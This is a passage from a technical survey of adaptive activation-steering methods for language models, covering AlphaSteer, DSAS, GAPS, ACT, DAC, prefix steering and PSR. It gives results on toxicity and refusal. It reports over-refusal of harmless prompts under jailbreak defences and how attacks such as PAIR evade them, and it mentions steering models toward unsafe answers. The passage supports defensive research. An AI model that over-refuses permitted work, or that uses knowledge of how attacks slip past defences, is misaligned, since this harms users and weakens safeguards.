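Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues object that a map with d² parameters is prone to overfitting when data are scarce. The fit has far fewer free parameters than that, because every row of Δ is a multiple of the same w. The data therefore determine one weight per dimension, about as many as in a linear probe, and the projection leaves about 2,460 of these weights free in Llama. That is still more than the 2,000 harmful prompts, so without the penalty β the map could probably match v perfectly on all of them and do much worse on new ones.

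The runs with fewer harmless prompts still support their warning about scarce data. Extra flexibility also hurts. When Sheng and colleagues replaced the linear map with a small neural network, Llama resisted slightly more attacks (93.4%) but answered only 63.6% of the safe XSTest questions, and its utility score dropped to 56.1. They suspect the network overfit.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also object that AlphaSteer's map can only add a vector, whereas DSAS can scale many kinds of intervention.

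Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test larger models or reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before they answer. AlphaSteer also worked on their smallest models, which had 1 and 3 billion parameters. It raised resistance to 97.6% and 94.1% and lowered utility by less than two points. Reasoning models could be harder because the harmless sample contains only the last token of each prompt, and hidden states in the middle of a long deliberation may use directions that the sample doesn't cover.

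### Tests and extensions by other groups

Canesse and colleagues refitted AlphaSteer on five models, including the 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout. For each model, they collected 50 harmful requests that it had answered. They then had another model, Mistral Large, write 19 harmful variants of each request, five harmless variants with the same structure, and five harmless variants that reused the harmful words. The table shows percentages before and after steering.

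| Model | Harmful requests refused | Similar harmless prompts answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 → 92.5 | 98.6 → 94.2 | 66.5 → 61.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 → 73.2 | 99.2 → 95.8 | 62.0 → 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 → 87.7 | 97.1 → 73.8 | 68.3 → 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 65.8 | 98.8 → 94.8 | 58.4 → 48.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0 → 79.7 | 98.6 → 74.8 | not reported |

AlphaSteer still works on the largest model, but it causes many more false refusals than its own paper suggests. Llama 3.1 8B refused about a quarter of the similar harmless prompts, even though Canesse and colleagues had tuned the steering strength on held-out prompts of the same kinds. Most of its false refusals came from shared structure rather than shared words.

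The null space likely explains this. The harmless sample in this test was Alpaca and Coconot, which are mostly plain instructions, while some of the harmful requests were multiple-choice questions. If that format appears mainly in the harmful examples, its direction has a small eigenvalue, and the fit can use it as a sign of harm. A harmless multiple-choice question would then be like the toy prompt at (1, 0.2). MMLU is also multiple-choice, which may be why performance on it fell when performance on the ordinary tasks in the original paper did not.

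AlphaSteer is also less effective against attacks missing from its training data. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained it on Mistral 7B with a growing number of attack families and measured harmful answers with StrongREJECT, a score on which lower is safer. With only GCG, an optimised-suffix attack, in the training data, the score was 8.8 on GCG and averaged 32.3 on five other families. Adding AutoDAN cut the score on AutoDAN from 35.8 to 1.9, but the score on PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewording the request, only fell from 38.5 to 37.5. Once PAIR was in the training data, its score fell to 7.8.

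Chen and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, deliberately limited the training attacks. Sheng and colleagues included a thousand varied jailbreaks in their training data, which probably explains why their version transferred much better. An attack can get a large score only if it resembles the harmful training examples in some direction that P retains, so variety matters in the harmful examples as well as the harmless ones.

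*TERM* (2026), which presents another jailbreak defence, reports far less over-refusal on XSTest for its own method than for AlphaSteer. On Gemma, for example, the rates are 5.2% and 20.8%. The AlphaSteer figures match those Sheng and colleagues published, so they do not appear to come from a new run. Gemma showed most of this over-refusal even without steering.

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces NullSteer, which applies the same projection to models that take images as well as text. NullSteer's sample of harmless inputs must therefore cover the directions that harmless combinations of images and text use.

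## Scaling strength token by token and neuron by neuron: DSAS and GAPS

Most of the refusal methods described so far use the prompt to determine whether to steer the answer. DSAS adjusts steering at every token, and GAPS also adjusts it separately for each hidden-state coordinate, which Fereidouni and colleagues call a neuron. Both methods were tested mainly on toxicity, where finer control makes sense because a long sentence may contain only one offensive word.

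### Turning a probe's output into a strength

A simpler way to grade the push is to let a small network choose one strength for each prompt. Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, trained such a controller for refusal. It reads the hidden states of the prompt's last token in the last third of the layers, and outputs a strength s and a weight w for each layer. The push at layer l is

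push = α · s · w_l · v

The training target for s is 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, so s is in effect the output of a harmfulness probe. The same s applies to every token of the answer, so if a harmful prompt resembles a harmless one closely enough to bring s near zero, the whole answer goes unsteered.

On Llama 3.1 8B, refusals on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, rose from 32.0% to 93.0%, while the MMLU score fell from 63.0% to 60.8%. The AlpacaEval win rate stayed at about 50% at α = 2 but fell to 42.1% at α = 4. If s were exactly zero on harmless prompts, raising α would not affect them, so the controller must still steer at least some of them slightly. The AlpacaEval prompts were also easy to recognise as harmless, because the harmless training examples came from Alpaca.

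The layer weights are harder to interpret. The training loss measures only the error in s, so the output units that produce the layer weights receive no training signal of their own. Hegazy and colleagues argue that training shapes these weights indirectly, through a hidden layer they share with s. The weights average 0.509, close to what untrained units would give. Yet setting every weight to 0.5 reduced ToxicChat refusals to 71.8%, a large drop that the published training procedure doesn't explain.

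Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, had already tied strength to a probe, in their case one for truthfulness. Their method, ACT, steers attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. A probe on each chosen head estimates how truthful its current activation looks:

strength = α · (1 − p(truthful) + β)

The constant β shifts the strength up or down for all activations. With a positive β, even an activation that the probe classifies as truthful with complete certainty is steered somewhat.

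ACT also uses several steering vectors, which it gets by clustering the training questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs, the extra vectors added about 13 points to LLaMA 7B's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness, while adapting the strength added about two. The model scored 23.1 without steering, 27.6 with one vector at constant strength, and 29.7 with one vector at adaptive strength. With several vectors, it scored 40.4 at constant strength and 42.3 with the full method, which also adapts the strength.

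*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) later compared ACT with steering only the first one or five tokens on OLMo 3 7B. Adaptive strengths changed behaviour more in several settings but did not consistently improve both behaviour and capability.

ACT's probes are trained only on true and false answers, so their training doesn't determine what p should be for other inputs, such as a request to write a poem. DSAS addresses this with a control set.

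### How DSAS builds its gate

Besides the control set, DSAS uses a source set, with examples of the behaviour to steer away from, and a target set, with examples of the behaviour to steer towards. For toxicity, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used 32 toxic sentences as the source, 32 non-toxic sentences as the target, and another 32 non-toxic sentences as the control. The steering vector contrasts the source with the target, while the gate contrasts the source with the control.

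Each steered layer has its own gate. To build it, DSAS averages the hidden states over the tokens of each sentence and reduces each average to five numbers with principal component analysis. It then trains a logistic probe to predict from these numbers whether the sentence came from the source set.

The reduction is a precaution against overfitting. With 64 sentences and more than a thousand dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate the two sets perfectly even if the labels are random. But the researchers found no significant overfitting without the reduction. Its clearest benefit was making training 40 to 57 times faster. After training, the reduction and the probe combine into one weighted sum of the original coordinates, so the gate takes little computation to run. On Qwen2.5 7B, DSAS generated text 2% to 6% more slowly than the same steering without a gate.

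When the model runs, DSAS applies the probe to each token separately and uses its probability g(h) to mix the original hidden state with the steered one:

h′ = (1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h)

Here T is any steering function. If it adds a vector, so that T(h) = h + αv, the mixture simplifies to

h′ = h + α · g(h) · v

This is the gated update with a soft gate. The mixture also works when T does more than add a vector. For example, LinEAS, one of the methods combined with DSAS, rescales and shifts every coordinate.

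The gates are trained on unsteered hidden states, but during generation they receive hidden states that were steered at earlier layers. If that steering has moved a token away from the toxic region, later gates give it a lower probability and steer it less.

A gate that learns nothing useful outputs about 0.5 for every token, which amounts to always-on steering at half strength. When the researchers added heavy noise to the training activations, the trade-off curve approached that of always-on steering at roughly half the strength. Random noise is therefore fairly harmless, but systematic errors may not be. For example, if a control set lacks informal writing, the probe could learn to treat slang as toxic and steer it strongly.

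DSAS can also skip any layer whose probe has low accuracy in cross-validation. For toxicity, the researchers found no benefit from skipping layers.

### Sentence labels for a token-level gate

The probe learns from whole sentences because the training data have no labels for which words make a sentence toxic. Labelling every token in a toxic sentence as toxic would train the probe to score "the" and "and" as toxic too. Averaging over the tokens in a sentence gives a steadier signal, but it leaves the scores of individual tokens largely undetermined.

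The reason is that the probe is linear before its final squashing step. For a sentence of K tokens with average hidden state h̄,

w · h̄ + b = (1/K) · Σ (w · h_k + b)

The score of a sentence is the average of its token scores. A ten-token sentence could score 2 because every token scores 2, which makes the gate 0.88 throughout. It could also score 2 because one insult scores 38 and the other nine tokens score −2, which makes the gate 1 on the insult and 0.12 elsewhere. The probe's output for the sentence is the same in both cases, so its training does not favor the more selective pattern.

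To find out which pattern is closer to reality, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues applied the toxicity gates to 2,000 online comments in which people had marked the toxic words. They averaged the gate values over all layers and measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic token has a higher value than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Random gates would score 0.5. Within toxic comments, DSAS scored 0.70 on both Qwen models and 0.76 on Gemma 2 2B. Gate values therefore tend to be higher on toxic tokens, but the non-toxic token has the higher value in about 24–30% of pairs.

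That test may not match what steering needs. The hidden state at one token determines the next token, so DSAS has to steer at the token before an insult to prevent it. A gate that opens slightly early would score lower on this test but work better in use.

The researchers also tested whether the gates' probabilities are realistic on 600 new comments. The gates classified 76% to 80% of them correctly, and their probabilities differed from the actual share of toxic comments by 2.5 to 4.9 percentage points on average. But this test again used sentence averages. Individual tokens vary more, so a gate that is well calibrated on sentences can still take extreme values on single tokens.

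Averaging also affects the strength, because the steering vector is the difference between two sets of sentence averages, and the many ordinary words in toxic sentences bring those averages closer together. In Gemma 2 2B, the distance between tokens that scored above 0.75 on the probe and those that scored below 0.25 was on average 2.84 times the distance between the source and target sentences. The researchers cite this as a reason to use an α above 1 with DSAS. The exact ratio means less than it seems to, because choosing tokens with extreme scores guarantees a wide gap between the groups. A more basic reason for a larger α is that the gate multiplies the push by a number below 1.

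### Training the gate and the steering together

In a second version of DSAS, the gate and the steering function learn together. The researchers built it on LinEAS, whose training makes steered source sentences resemble target sentences:

loss = (distance between steered source and target averages) + γ · (change in control averages)

The first term compares the two distributions at each layer. The second, the control penalty, is the squared distance between each control sentence's average hidden state before and after steering. Without the penalty, the loss does not reward closing the gate, and the gate learned values close to 1 for every token, which amounts to LinEAS without a gate.

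The researchers set γ to 1 and tested other values on Qwen2.5 1.5B. Raising γ from 0.02 to 1 reduced the increase in perplexity from 0.44 to 0.12 and left toxicity at about 12%, less than half of the unsteered 25.5%. Over that range, the penalty therefore protected ordinary text with almost no loss of toxicity reduction. At γ = 50, the penalty suppressed steering almost entirely, and toxicity rose to 23%.

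Joint training removes the need for toxic or non-toxic labels on the gate's output, and it lets the gate learn from hidden states that earlier layers have already steered. The researchers also replaced the usual squashing function with one that sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so this gate's output can exceed 1. Joint training did better than separate training on Gemma, but on Qwen2.5 7B the version with the usual squashing function did not improve the trade-off curve over plain LinEAS.

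### Toxicity under a fixed budget

For the main test, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues had each model continue prompts designed to elicit toxic text, then scored the continuations with a classifier. They steered the output of the attention step in every layer and varied the steering strength to trace a trade-off curve for each method. DSAS generally improved the curves of all three methods they combined it with.

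To compare more methods in one table, they also set fixed limits on side effects. Each method used the strength that gave the lowest toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3%. These limits are relative, so Qwen2.5 1.5B, which scored 60.8 on MMLU, had to stay above 59.0. The table gives toxicity in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
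|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| Mean difference | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| Mean difference + DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
| ITI | 16.50 | 6.97 | 18.76 |
| ITI + DSAS | 11.79 | 3.17 | 13.84 |
| LinEAS | 9.78 | 6.50 | 15.57 |
| LinEAS + DSAS | 3.98 | 2.26 | 12.80 |
| LinEAS + DSAS, trained jointly | 5.18 | 1.64 | 12.89 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42 | 6.89 | 16.32 |

(ITI pushes at right angles to a classifier's boundary. The jointly trained row uses the gate that can exceed 1. With the usual squashing function, the figures were 6.11, 0.91 and 14.83.)

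In all nine comparisons, steering left less toxicity with the DSAS gate than without it. For mean-difference steering, the reduction was 23% to 37%. Because the gate reduces the damage to ordinary text, a larger α fits within the budget, and toxic tokens receive a stronger push than they could under always-on steering.

The researchers also tried weighting toxic examples more heavily when training the probe, so that the gate opened more readily. This reduced toxicity too, but the trade-off was generally worse than with a higher α. Opening the gate more readily also strengthens steering on harmless tokens that resemble toxic ones, whereas raising α has little effect on tokens whose gate value is near zero.

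AlphaSteer did worse than eight of the nine combinations with separately trained DSAS gates, and on two models it did worse than always-on mean-difference steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on little data. Sheng and colleagues had found serious damage even with 3,000 harmless prompts, and AlphaSteer had far fewer here if it was given the same few dozen sentences as the other methods. The comparison is therefore useful to someone with 32 examples, but it doesn't show how the methods compare when there are thousands of examples.

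DSAS wasn't the best in every comparison either. On Qwen2.5 7B, CAST reached 11.13%, lower than DSAS combined with ITI or LinEAS. The budget also covers only damage measured on encyclopedia sentences and exam questions. A medical question about genitals or a news report that quotes a slur would be a harder test of whether the gate spares harmless text.

### A ban on bananas

To illustrate the method without printing offensive text, the researchers used bananas as a stand-in for toxicity. The source set had 32 sentences about bananas, and the target set had 32 stock refusals. For the control set, they wrote sentences with a similar structure about other things. For example, "The scientific name for the banana plant is Musa" became a sentence about the domestic cat.

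This example needs a separate control set because the target is so narrow. The probes' accuracy varied widely between layers, so here the researchers steered only the layers where it was above 75%.

They then had the model continue two texts, with α set to 1 for always-on steering and 2 for DSAS. One text began "A monkey loves eating" and the other "Once upon a time".

| Method | "A monkey loves eating" | "Once upon a time" |
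|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | bananas, 20 a day for breakfast | an old man in the forest with two sons |
| Mean difference | bananas, in a sum about apples | creating an instance of a "User" class in code |
| Mean difference + DSAS | numbers, then a file called 1.txt | an old man with many children |
| ITI | bananas, in a sum about apples | a piece of code |
| ITI + DSAS | cheese, by the hour | an old man with many children |

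Always-on steering fails in both columns. It changes the fairy tale's topic to programming, and the monkey in the other text still eats bananas. At twice the strength, DSAS keeps the fairy tale close to the original and removes bananas from the other text.

The gate values were high in the opening about the monkey, even though the word "banana" doesn't appear there. The gate evidently responds to a context in which the model is likely to mention bananas, and this is necessary to stop the word from appearing.

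The steered text is less convincing. One continuation about the monkey drifts into nonsense about files, and none of the continuations is a refusal, even though the target set contained only refusals.

The researchers also applied DSAS to an image generator, to blur pictures of bananas and leave others sharp. It mostly blurred the right pictures, but usually the whole scene rather than only the banana.

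### Choosing neurons: the two gates in GAPS

When the DSAS gate opens, it still pushes all the neurons. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that many of those pushes are wasted. Some neurons carry no information about toxicity, and others may already have the value they would have in non-toxic text. The mask that GAPS adds to the gated update therefore has two parts:

m(h) = m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)

The token-level gate g can come from DSAS or CAST. The vector v is the non-toxic mean minus the toxic mean, so adding it moves the hidden state away from toxicity.

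The separability gate, m_sep, removes neurons that don't distinguish toxic from non-toxic text. For each neuron, GAPS computes the AUROC, which is the probability that a random toxic example has a higher activation than a random non-toxic one. An uninformative neuron has an AUROC of 0.5. A neuron is useful if its AUROC is well above or below that, since toxicity can raise one neuron's activation and lower another's.

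Even a useless neuron will miss 0.5 by a little in a finite sample. With N₁ toxic and N₂ non-toxic examples, the standard deviation of this chance error is

σ₀ = √((N₁ + N₂ + 1) / (12 · N₁ · N₂))

GAPS keeps a neuron if its AUROC differs from 0.5 by more than 7σ₀. For toxicity, Fereidouni and colleagues used 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic examples, which gives σ₀ = 0.0058 and keeps every neuron with an AUROC below 0.46 or above 0.54. A neuron is very unlikely to pass this test by chance, but it can pass while carrying little information about toxicity. For example, a neuron with an AUROC of 0.55 passes, although it puts a toxic and a non-toxic example in the right order only 55% of the time.

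With too little data, the same rule would block every neuron. For the 32 examples per set that DSAS used, σ₀ is 0.073 and 7σ₀ is 0.51, but an AUROC can't differ from 0.5 by more than 0.5. A neuron that separates the two sets perfectly would need at least 34 examples in each to pass.

The posterior gate, m_post, decides at each token whether a neuron currently looks toxic. GAPS fits two normal distributions to each neuron, one to its activations on toxic examples and one to those on non-toxic examples. If toxic and non-toxic are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

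p(toxic | x) = f_toxic(x) / (f_toxic(x) + f_non-toxic(x))

where x is the neuron's activation and f is the height of each curve at x. GAPS pushes the neuron only if this probability exceeds one half, in other words if the toxic curve is higher.

### One neuron by hand

Suppose a neuron's activation has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on toxic text, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on non-toxic text. Its entry in v is 0 − 1 = −1. Its AUROC is about 0.81, so it passes the separability gate.

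At an activation of 0.8, the two curves have heights

f_toxic(0.8) = (0.399 / 1) · e^(−(0.8 − 1)² / 2) = 0.391

f_non-toxic(0.8) = (0.399 / 0.5) · e^(−0.8² / (2 · 0.5²)) = 0.222

and the probability is 0.391 / (0.391 + 0.222) = 0.64. The gate opens. With α = 1 and a token-level gate of 0.6, the push is −0.6. The table adds two other activations.

| Activation | Toxic curve | Non-toxic curve | p(toxic) | After steering |
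|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.391 | 0.222 | 0.64 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.312 | 0.666 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| −1.5 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.66 | −2.1 |

The first two rows work as intended. DSAS alone would have moved the second activation from 0.3 to −0.3, although it already looked non-toxic.

The last row is a side effect of the unequal spreads. An activation of −1.5 is unusual for either kind of text, but the wider toxic curve is higher there, so GAPS pushes the neuron further down, away from both means. This should be rare when the two spreads are similar, because the curves then cross a second time only at very extreme values.

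Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge that assuming equal prior odds is another simplification. Most text isn't toxic, so a realistic prior would require stronger evidence before steering a neuron. At odds of nine to one against toxicity, the first neuron in the table would stay unsteered. The token-level gate partly compensates for this because it has already reduced the steering on tokens that look harmless.

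### Which of the two gates does most of the work

Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS on Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 1.7B. They sampled ten continuations for each of 500 toxic prompts and counted those that a classifier labelled toxic. They also tested it on removing seven concepts, such as football, babies and clouds, using GPT-4o mini to judge whether each continuation mentioned the concept. The budget was the same as in the DSAS paper, except that they measured MMLU by the probability the model gave to the correct option. The concept columns show how often the steered model mentioned a concept, as a percentage of the unsteered rate.

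| Method | Toxicity, Gemma | Toxicity, Qwen | Concepts, Gemma | Concepts, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52 | 6.42 | 100 | 100 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 | 68.0 | 66.4 |
| DSAS + separability gate | 2.06 | 3.18 | 71.3 | 63.9 |
| DSAS + posterior gate | 1.26 | 1.86 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| DSAS + both gates | 0.48 | 2.32 | 53.1 | 59.2 |

On Gemma, the posterior gate alone accounts for about three quarters of the improvement over DSAS in toxicity. It beat the separability gate in all four columns here, and in three of four when the researchers used CAST as the token-level gate. In every setting, it also beat a simpler rule that steered a neuron whenever its activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of the toxic mean, a range that can include many non-toxic activations.

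Adding the separability gate to the posterior gate usually helps a little. A neuron with no information has two nearly identical curves, so the posterior gate opens more or less at random, and the separability gate stops those pushes. But on Qwen, the combination did worse on toxicity than the posterior gate alone.

The lowest toxicity rate, 0.48%, means 24 toxic continuations out of 5,000, compared with 176 for DSAS. However, perplexity rose to 16.54, from 15.76 for DSAS and 16.06 for the unsteered model. The posterior gate alone had a toxicity rate of 1.26% and a perplexity of 15.29, so someone who cares about fluency might prefer it.

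The researchers chose the threshold of 7σ₀ on the same model and task that produced the best result, which favours GAPS somewhat. The effect is probably small, since thresholds from 5 to 9 gave toxicity rates between 0.40% and 0.70%.

A larger caveat is that this comparison did not use DSAS in its original form. Fereidouni and colleagues steered the full hidden state at a single layer, whereas Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered the attention output throughout the model. The results show that choosing neurons improves a DSAS gate at one layer, but not how much it would add to the original DSAS, where later layers can already steer tokens less if earlier layers have corrected them.

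The gain on concept removal was also much smaller. Even with both gates, the models mentioned the unwanted concepts more than half as often as before. Toxic continuations were rare to begin with on these models, while a context about football makes a model much more likely to mention football again.

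## Changing the strength during generation: schedules by position and by effect on the output

DSAS and GAPS detect signs of toxicity in the hidden state. Other methods need no detector of unwanted content, because they set the steering strength by a token's position in the answer or by how much steering would change the next word. They suit cases where the operator already knows the behaviour is wanted, such as answering in Italian, and only has to choose how strongly to steer at each step.

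### Fixed schedules

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, compared three schedules on Mistral 7B. For an answer of M tokens, the strength at token i is

Start: αᵢ = α for the first token and 0 afterwards

Fixed: αᵢ = α throughout

Diminishing: αᵢ = α · (1 − (i − 1)/(M − 1))

The steering targets were a language, safe or unsafe answers, and formal or informal style. The Start schedule almost never produced the requested language. For example, when asked in English for two types of desert biome and steered towards Italian, the model began with "Due", the Italian for "two", but continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". Fixed steering at α = 1 gave a sensible Italian answer, but at α = 4 it gave Italian words that made no sense.

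The diminishing schedule kept most of the steering effect and lost less fluency, but no single α suited every behaviour. Steering toward Chinese required a high strength and tolerated it, while steering for formality reduced fluency even at low strengths.

### Strength from the effect on the next word

To avoid tuning α for each behaviour, Scalena and colleagues proposed Dynamic Activation Composition (DAC). At every step, DAC runs the model once without steering and once with α = 2. From each run it keeps the likeliest tokens, just enough to reach a chosen share of the probability, and merges the two lists. It then rescales both sets of probabilities over the merged list and measures how far apart they are with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

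KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) · ln(p(t) / q(t))

αᵢ = min(KL(p‖q), 2)

Here p is the unsteered distribution and q is the steered one. In this example, the vocabulary has four words, the model is steered towards Italian, and the share is 0.5.

| Word | Unsteered | Steered at 2 | Unsteered, rescaled | Steered, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| types | 0.20 | 0.05 | dropped | dropped |
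| Due | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| tipi | 0.05 | 0.20 | dropped | dropped |

"Two" alone has at least half of the probability without steering, and "Due" alone has at least half with steering, so the merged list contains these two words. The divergence is 0.8 · ln 4 + 0.2 · ln(1/4) = 0.83, so DAC sets the steering strength to 0.83.

Suppose at the next step both runs give "tipi" more than half the probability. The merged list then contains only that word, and its rescaled probability is 1 in both runs, so the divergence is zero and steering stops. In the experiments, the strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens. Steering towards a language faded once the model had written a few words in it, and steering towards unsafe answers faded once the model had begun to comply.

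Using a divergence as the strength is convenient, but 0.83 is not guaranteed to be the right value. If the log-odds between "Two" and "Due" change in proportion to α, "Two" is still more likely at a strength of 0.83, by 56% to 44%. The strength also depends on how much probability the token lists cover, because longer lists include many unlikely tokens, which lower the divergence.

Scalena and colleagues tested DAC by steering toward a language and toward unsafe or informal answers at the same time. In most cases, DAC gave the best balance of control and fluency, but they tested it on only one model. It is also slow, because with two behaviours each token takes about four passes instead of one: an unsteered run, a trial run for each behaviour and a final run.

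### Limits on the divergence

A variant of DAC could also use the divergence to limit the strength, by trying several strengths at each step and picking the largest one whose divergence stays under a limit. The table continues the example, again assuming that log-odds change in proportion to α.

| Strength | Two | Due | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
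| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With a limit of 0.3, the variant picks a strength of 1, not far from DAC's 0.83. The two rules diverge once the text is Italian and steering no longer changes the next word. DAC's strength then drops to zero, while the variant picks the largest strength because all of them are within the limit. The variant limits how much steering can change the output at each step, but it doesn't stop steering once the text is Italian.

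Small changes at each token add up over a text. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the fact that the divergence between the steered and unsteered distributions over a whole text equals the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A limit of 0.3 per token therefore allows a total of up to 60 over 200 tokens. The equality requires putting the steered distribution first in the divergence and averaging over text from the steered model. DAC reverses the order and drops most of the vocabulary, so its values don't add up to that total.

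Measuring the divergence at every token takes a lot of computation. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) instead derives a bound on the divergence that a vector can cause and uses it to set the vector's scale. For small strengths, the divergence grows roughly with the square of α, as the first two rows of the table illustrate. Halving the permitted divergence therefore lowers the strength by only about 30%.

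### Steering only the first few tokens

Since DAC does most of its steering at the start, one could stop steering after that. In Prefix Steering, Zhu and Zhu steer only k positions, starting with the last token of the prompt. With k = 1, they change only that token's hidden state, and the model writes the whole answer without further steering.

The effect of steering can persist after the steering stops, either through the model's stored keys and values or through the text it has written. For each token it reads, a model stores a key, which affects how much later tokens attend to that token, and a value, which is the information they take from it. Steering the last prompt token changes its keys and values in the later layers, and every later token can attend to them. Steering can also change the text, and once a model has written "Sorry", it will probably go on to refuse even without further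 steering.

Zhu and Zhu show mathematically how one steered token could stand in for an added instruction. An attention head outputs a weighted average of the values v, with weights a that depend on the keys:

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

Adding a prompt token p puts one more term in each sum. Changing an existing token n has the same effect if its new weight and value are

a′ = aₙ + a_p

v′ = (aₙvₙ + a_p v_p) / (aₙ + a_p)

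For example, two tokens with weights 1 and 3 and values 0 and 4 contribute as much as one token with weight 4 and value 3. Such a change exists if some shift of the hidden state alters the weight without altering the value. The proof covers one attention head and holds the other hidden states fixed. The match is exact for only some of the later tokens, and it becomes harder to maintain as the instruction gets longer. The proof therefore makes the idea plausible but does not show that steering and prompting are equivalent in a whole model.

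The same analysis gives an exchange rate between duration and strength. To match steering at strength λ over several positions, a single position j needs

β = λ · (Σ aᵢ over the steered positions) / aⱼ

If the last prompt token receives four times as much attention as each of the next four tokens, steering it at twice the strength roughly matches steering all five. Among the strengths Zhu and Zhu tried, doubling came closest to the attention output of full steering. But a perfect match could also reproduce the damage full steering causes, so they chose strengths based on results from a small tuning set.

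The experiments covered four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The target behaviors were refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for the last line of a mathematics answer. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control that full steering gave, and lowered accuracy on exam questions and mathematics less. In some cases, full steering had the stronger effect.

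The formatting results are the most surprising, because the model writes the last line after its reasoning, long after steering has stopped. The stored keys and values seem to be the more likely explanation, unless the opening words already commit the model to a format. The experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations. One could test them directly by giving an unsteered model the steered opening as plain text and checking whether it still uses the format.

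The comparison with ACT on OLMo 3 7B also included constant steering, linear and exponential decay, and DAC. None of these consistently beat a short prefix on both control and accuracy either. The set-up may have favoured short prefixes somewhat. The available strengths differed by factors of ten, so constant steering may have lacked a good intermediate setting, and DAC and ACT used the main settings from their original papers, which tested other models.

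The results also seem to conflict with the failure of the Start schedule, which steers only at the last prompt token too. The difference may arise because Zhu and Zhu did not test a change of language and allowed pushes up to ten times the typical length of a hidden state. A refusal may also be easier to start with one push, because its first word commits the model to refusing, whereas "Due" could begin a sentence in either language.

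An operator can also spread a limited amount of steering over the whole answer. *Right Token, Right Time* fixes the share of tokens that may be steered and compares gates, the rules for choosing those tokens. One of its own two gates picks the tokens least aligned with the target behaviour, while a rival gate picks tokens at random. The paper reports that its gates preserve fluency and diversity better than the others when the share of steered tokens is the same.

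### Coefficients that imitate a prompt

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) derived the schedule for steering strength from the effect of a prompt. They ran the same answer through a model twice, once with an instruction that elicits a trait such as sycophancy and once without it. The difference between the two runs' hidden states at each token is the instruction's effect at that token. This effect was strong on some tokens and close to zero on others, so adding a constant vector imitates the instruction poorly.

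Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), learns a coefficient for each token from its hidden state:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Training fits w, b and v together. One version trains the steered hidden states to be close to the prompted ones, and another trains the model to make the prompted answers more likely. The formula resembles a probe-scaled gate, but PSR is trained on the size of a prompt's effect instead of on labels. The training answers all come from prompts that asked for the trait, so the coefficient indicates where in an answer to steer, not whether the request calls for steering.

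The table gives scores out of 100 for how strongly the answers expressed three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) when a judge rated their coherence at 80. The learned methods all use the version that matches hidden states.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Learned constant vector, one layer | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
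| PSR, one layer | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| Learned constant vector, every layer | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| PSR, every layer | 98.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 |

When steering is applied to a single layer, adapting the coefficient adds 10 to 12 points over a learned constant vector. On the two Llama models, learning the vector mattered more than adapting its strength. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered every layer, adapting the coefficients made almost no difference. They suggest that later layers redistribute the effect of constant steering to the appropriate tokens.

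The gap was much larger on formatting instructions. With single-layer PSR, trained to make the prompted answers more likely, four models followed 55% to 66% of the instructions, compared with 11% to 19% with a constant vector trained the same way and 62% to 86% with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte fixed α at 1 for both steering methods, so the constant vector might have done better with a tuned α. Some instructions also include a number, such as how many sections to write, and a vector for the general type of instruction can't convey that number.

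On AxBench, which tests 500 concepts per model and gives a score out of 2, PSR in every layer scored 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. On the smaller model, PSR's answers expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting's but were noticeably less relevant to the question.

### Going back after a wrong turn

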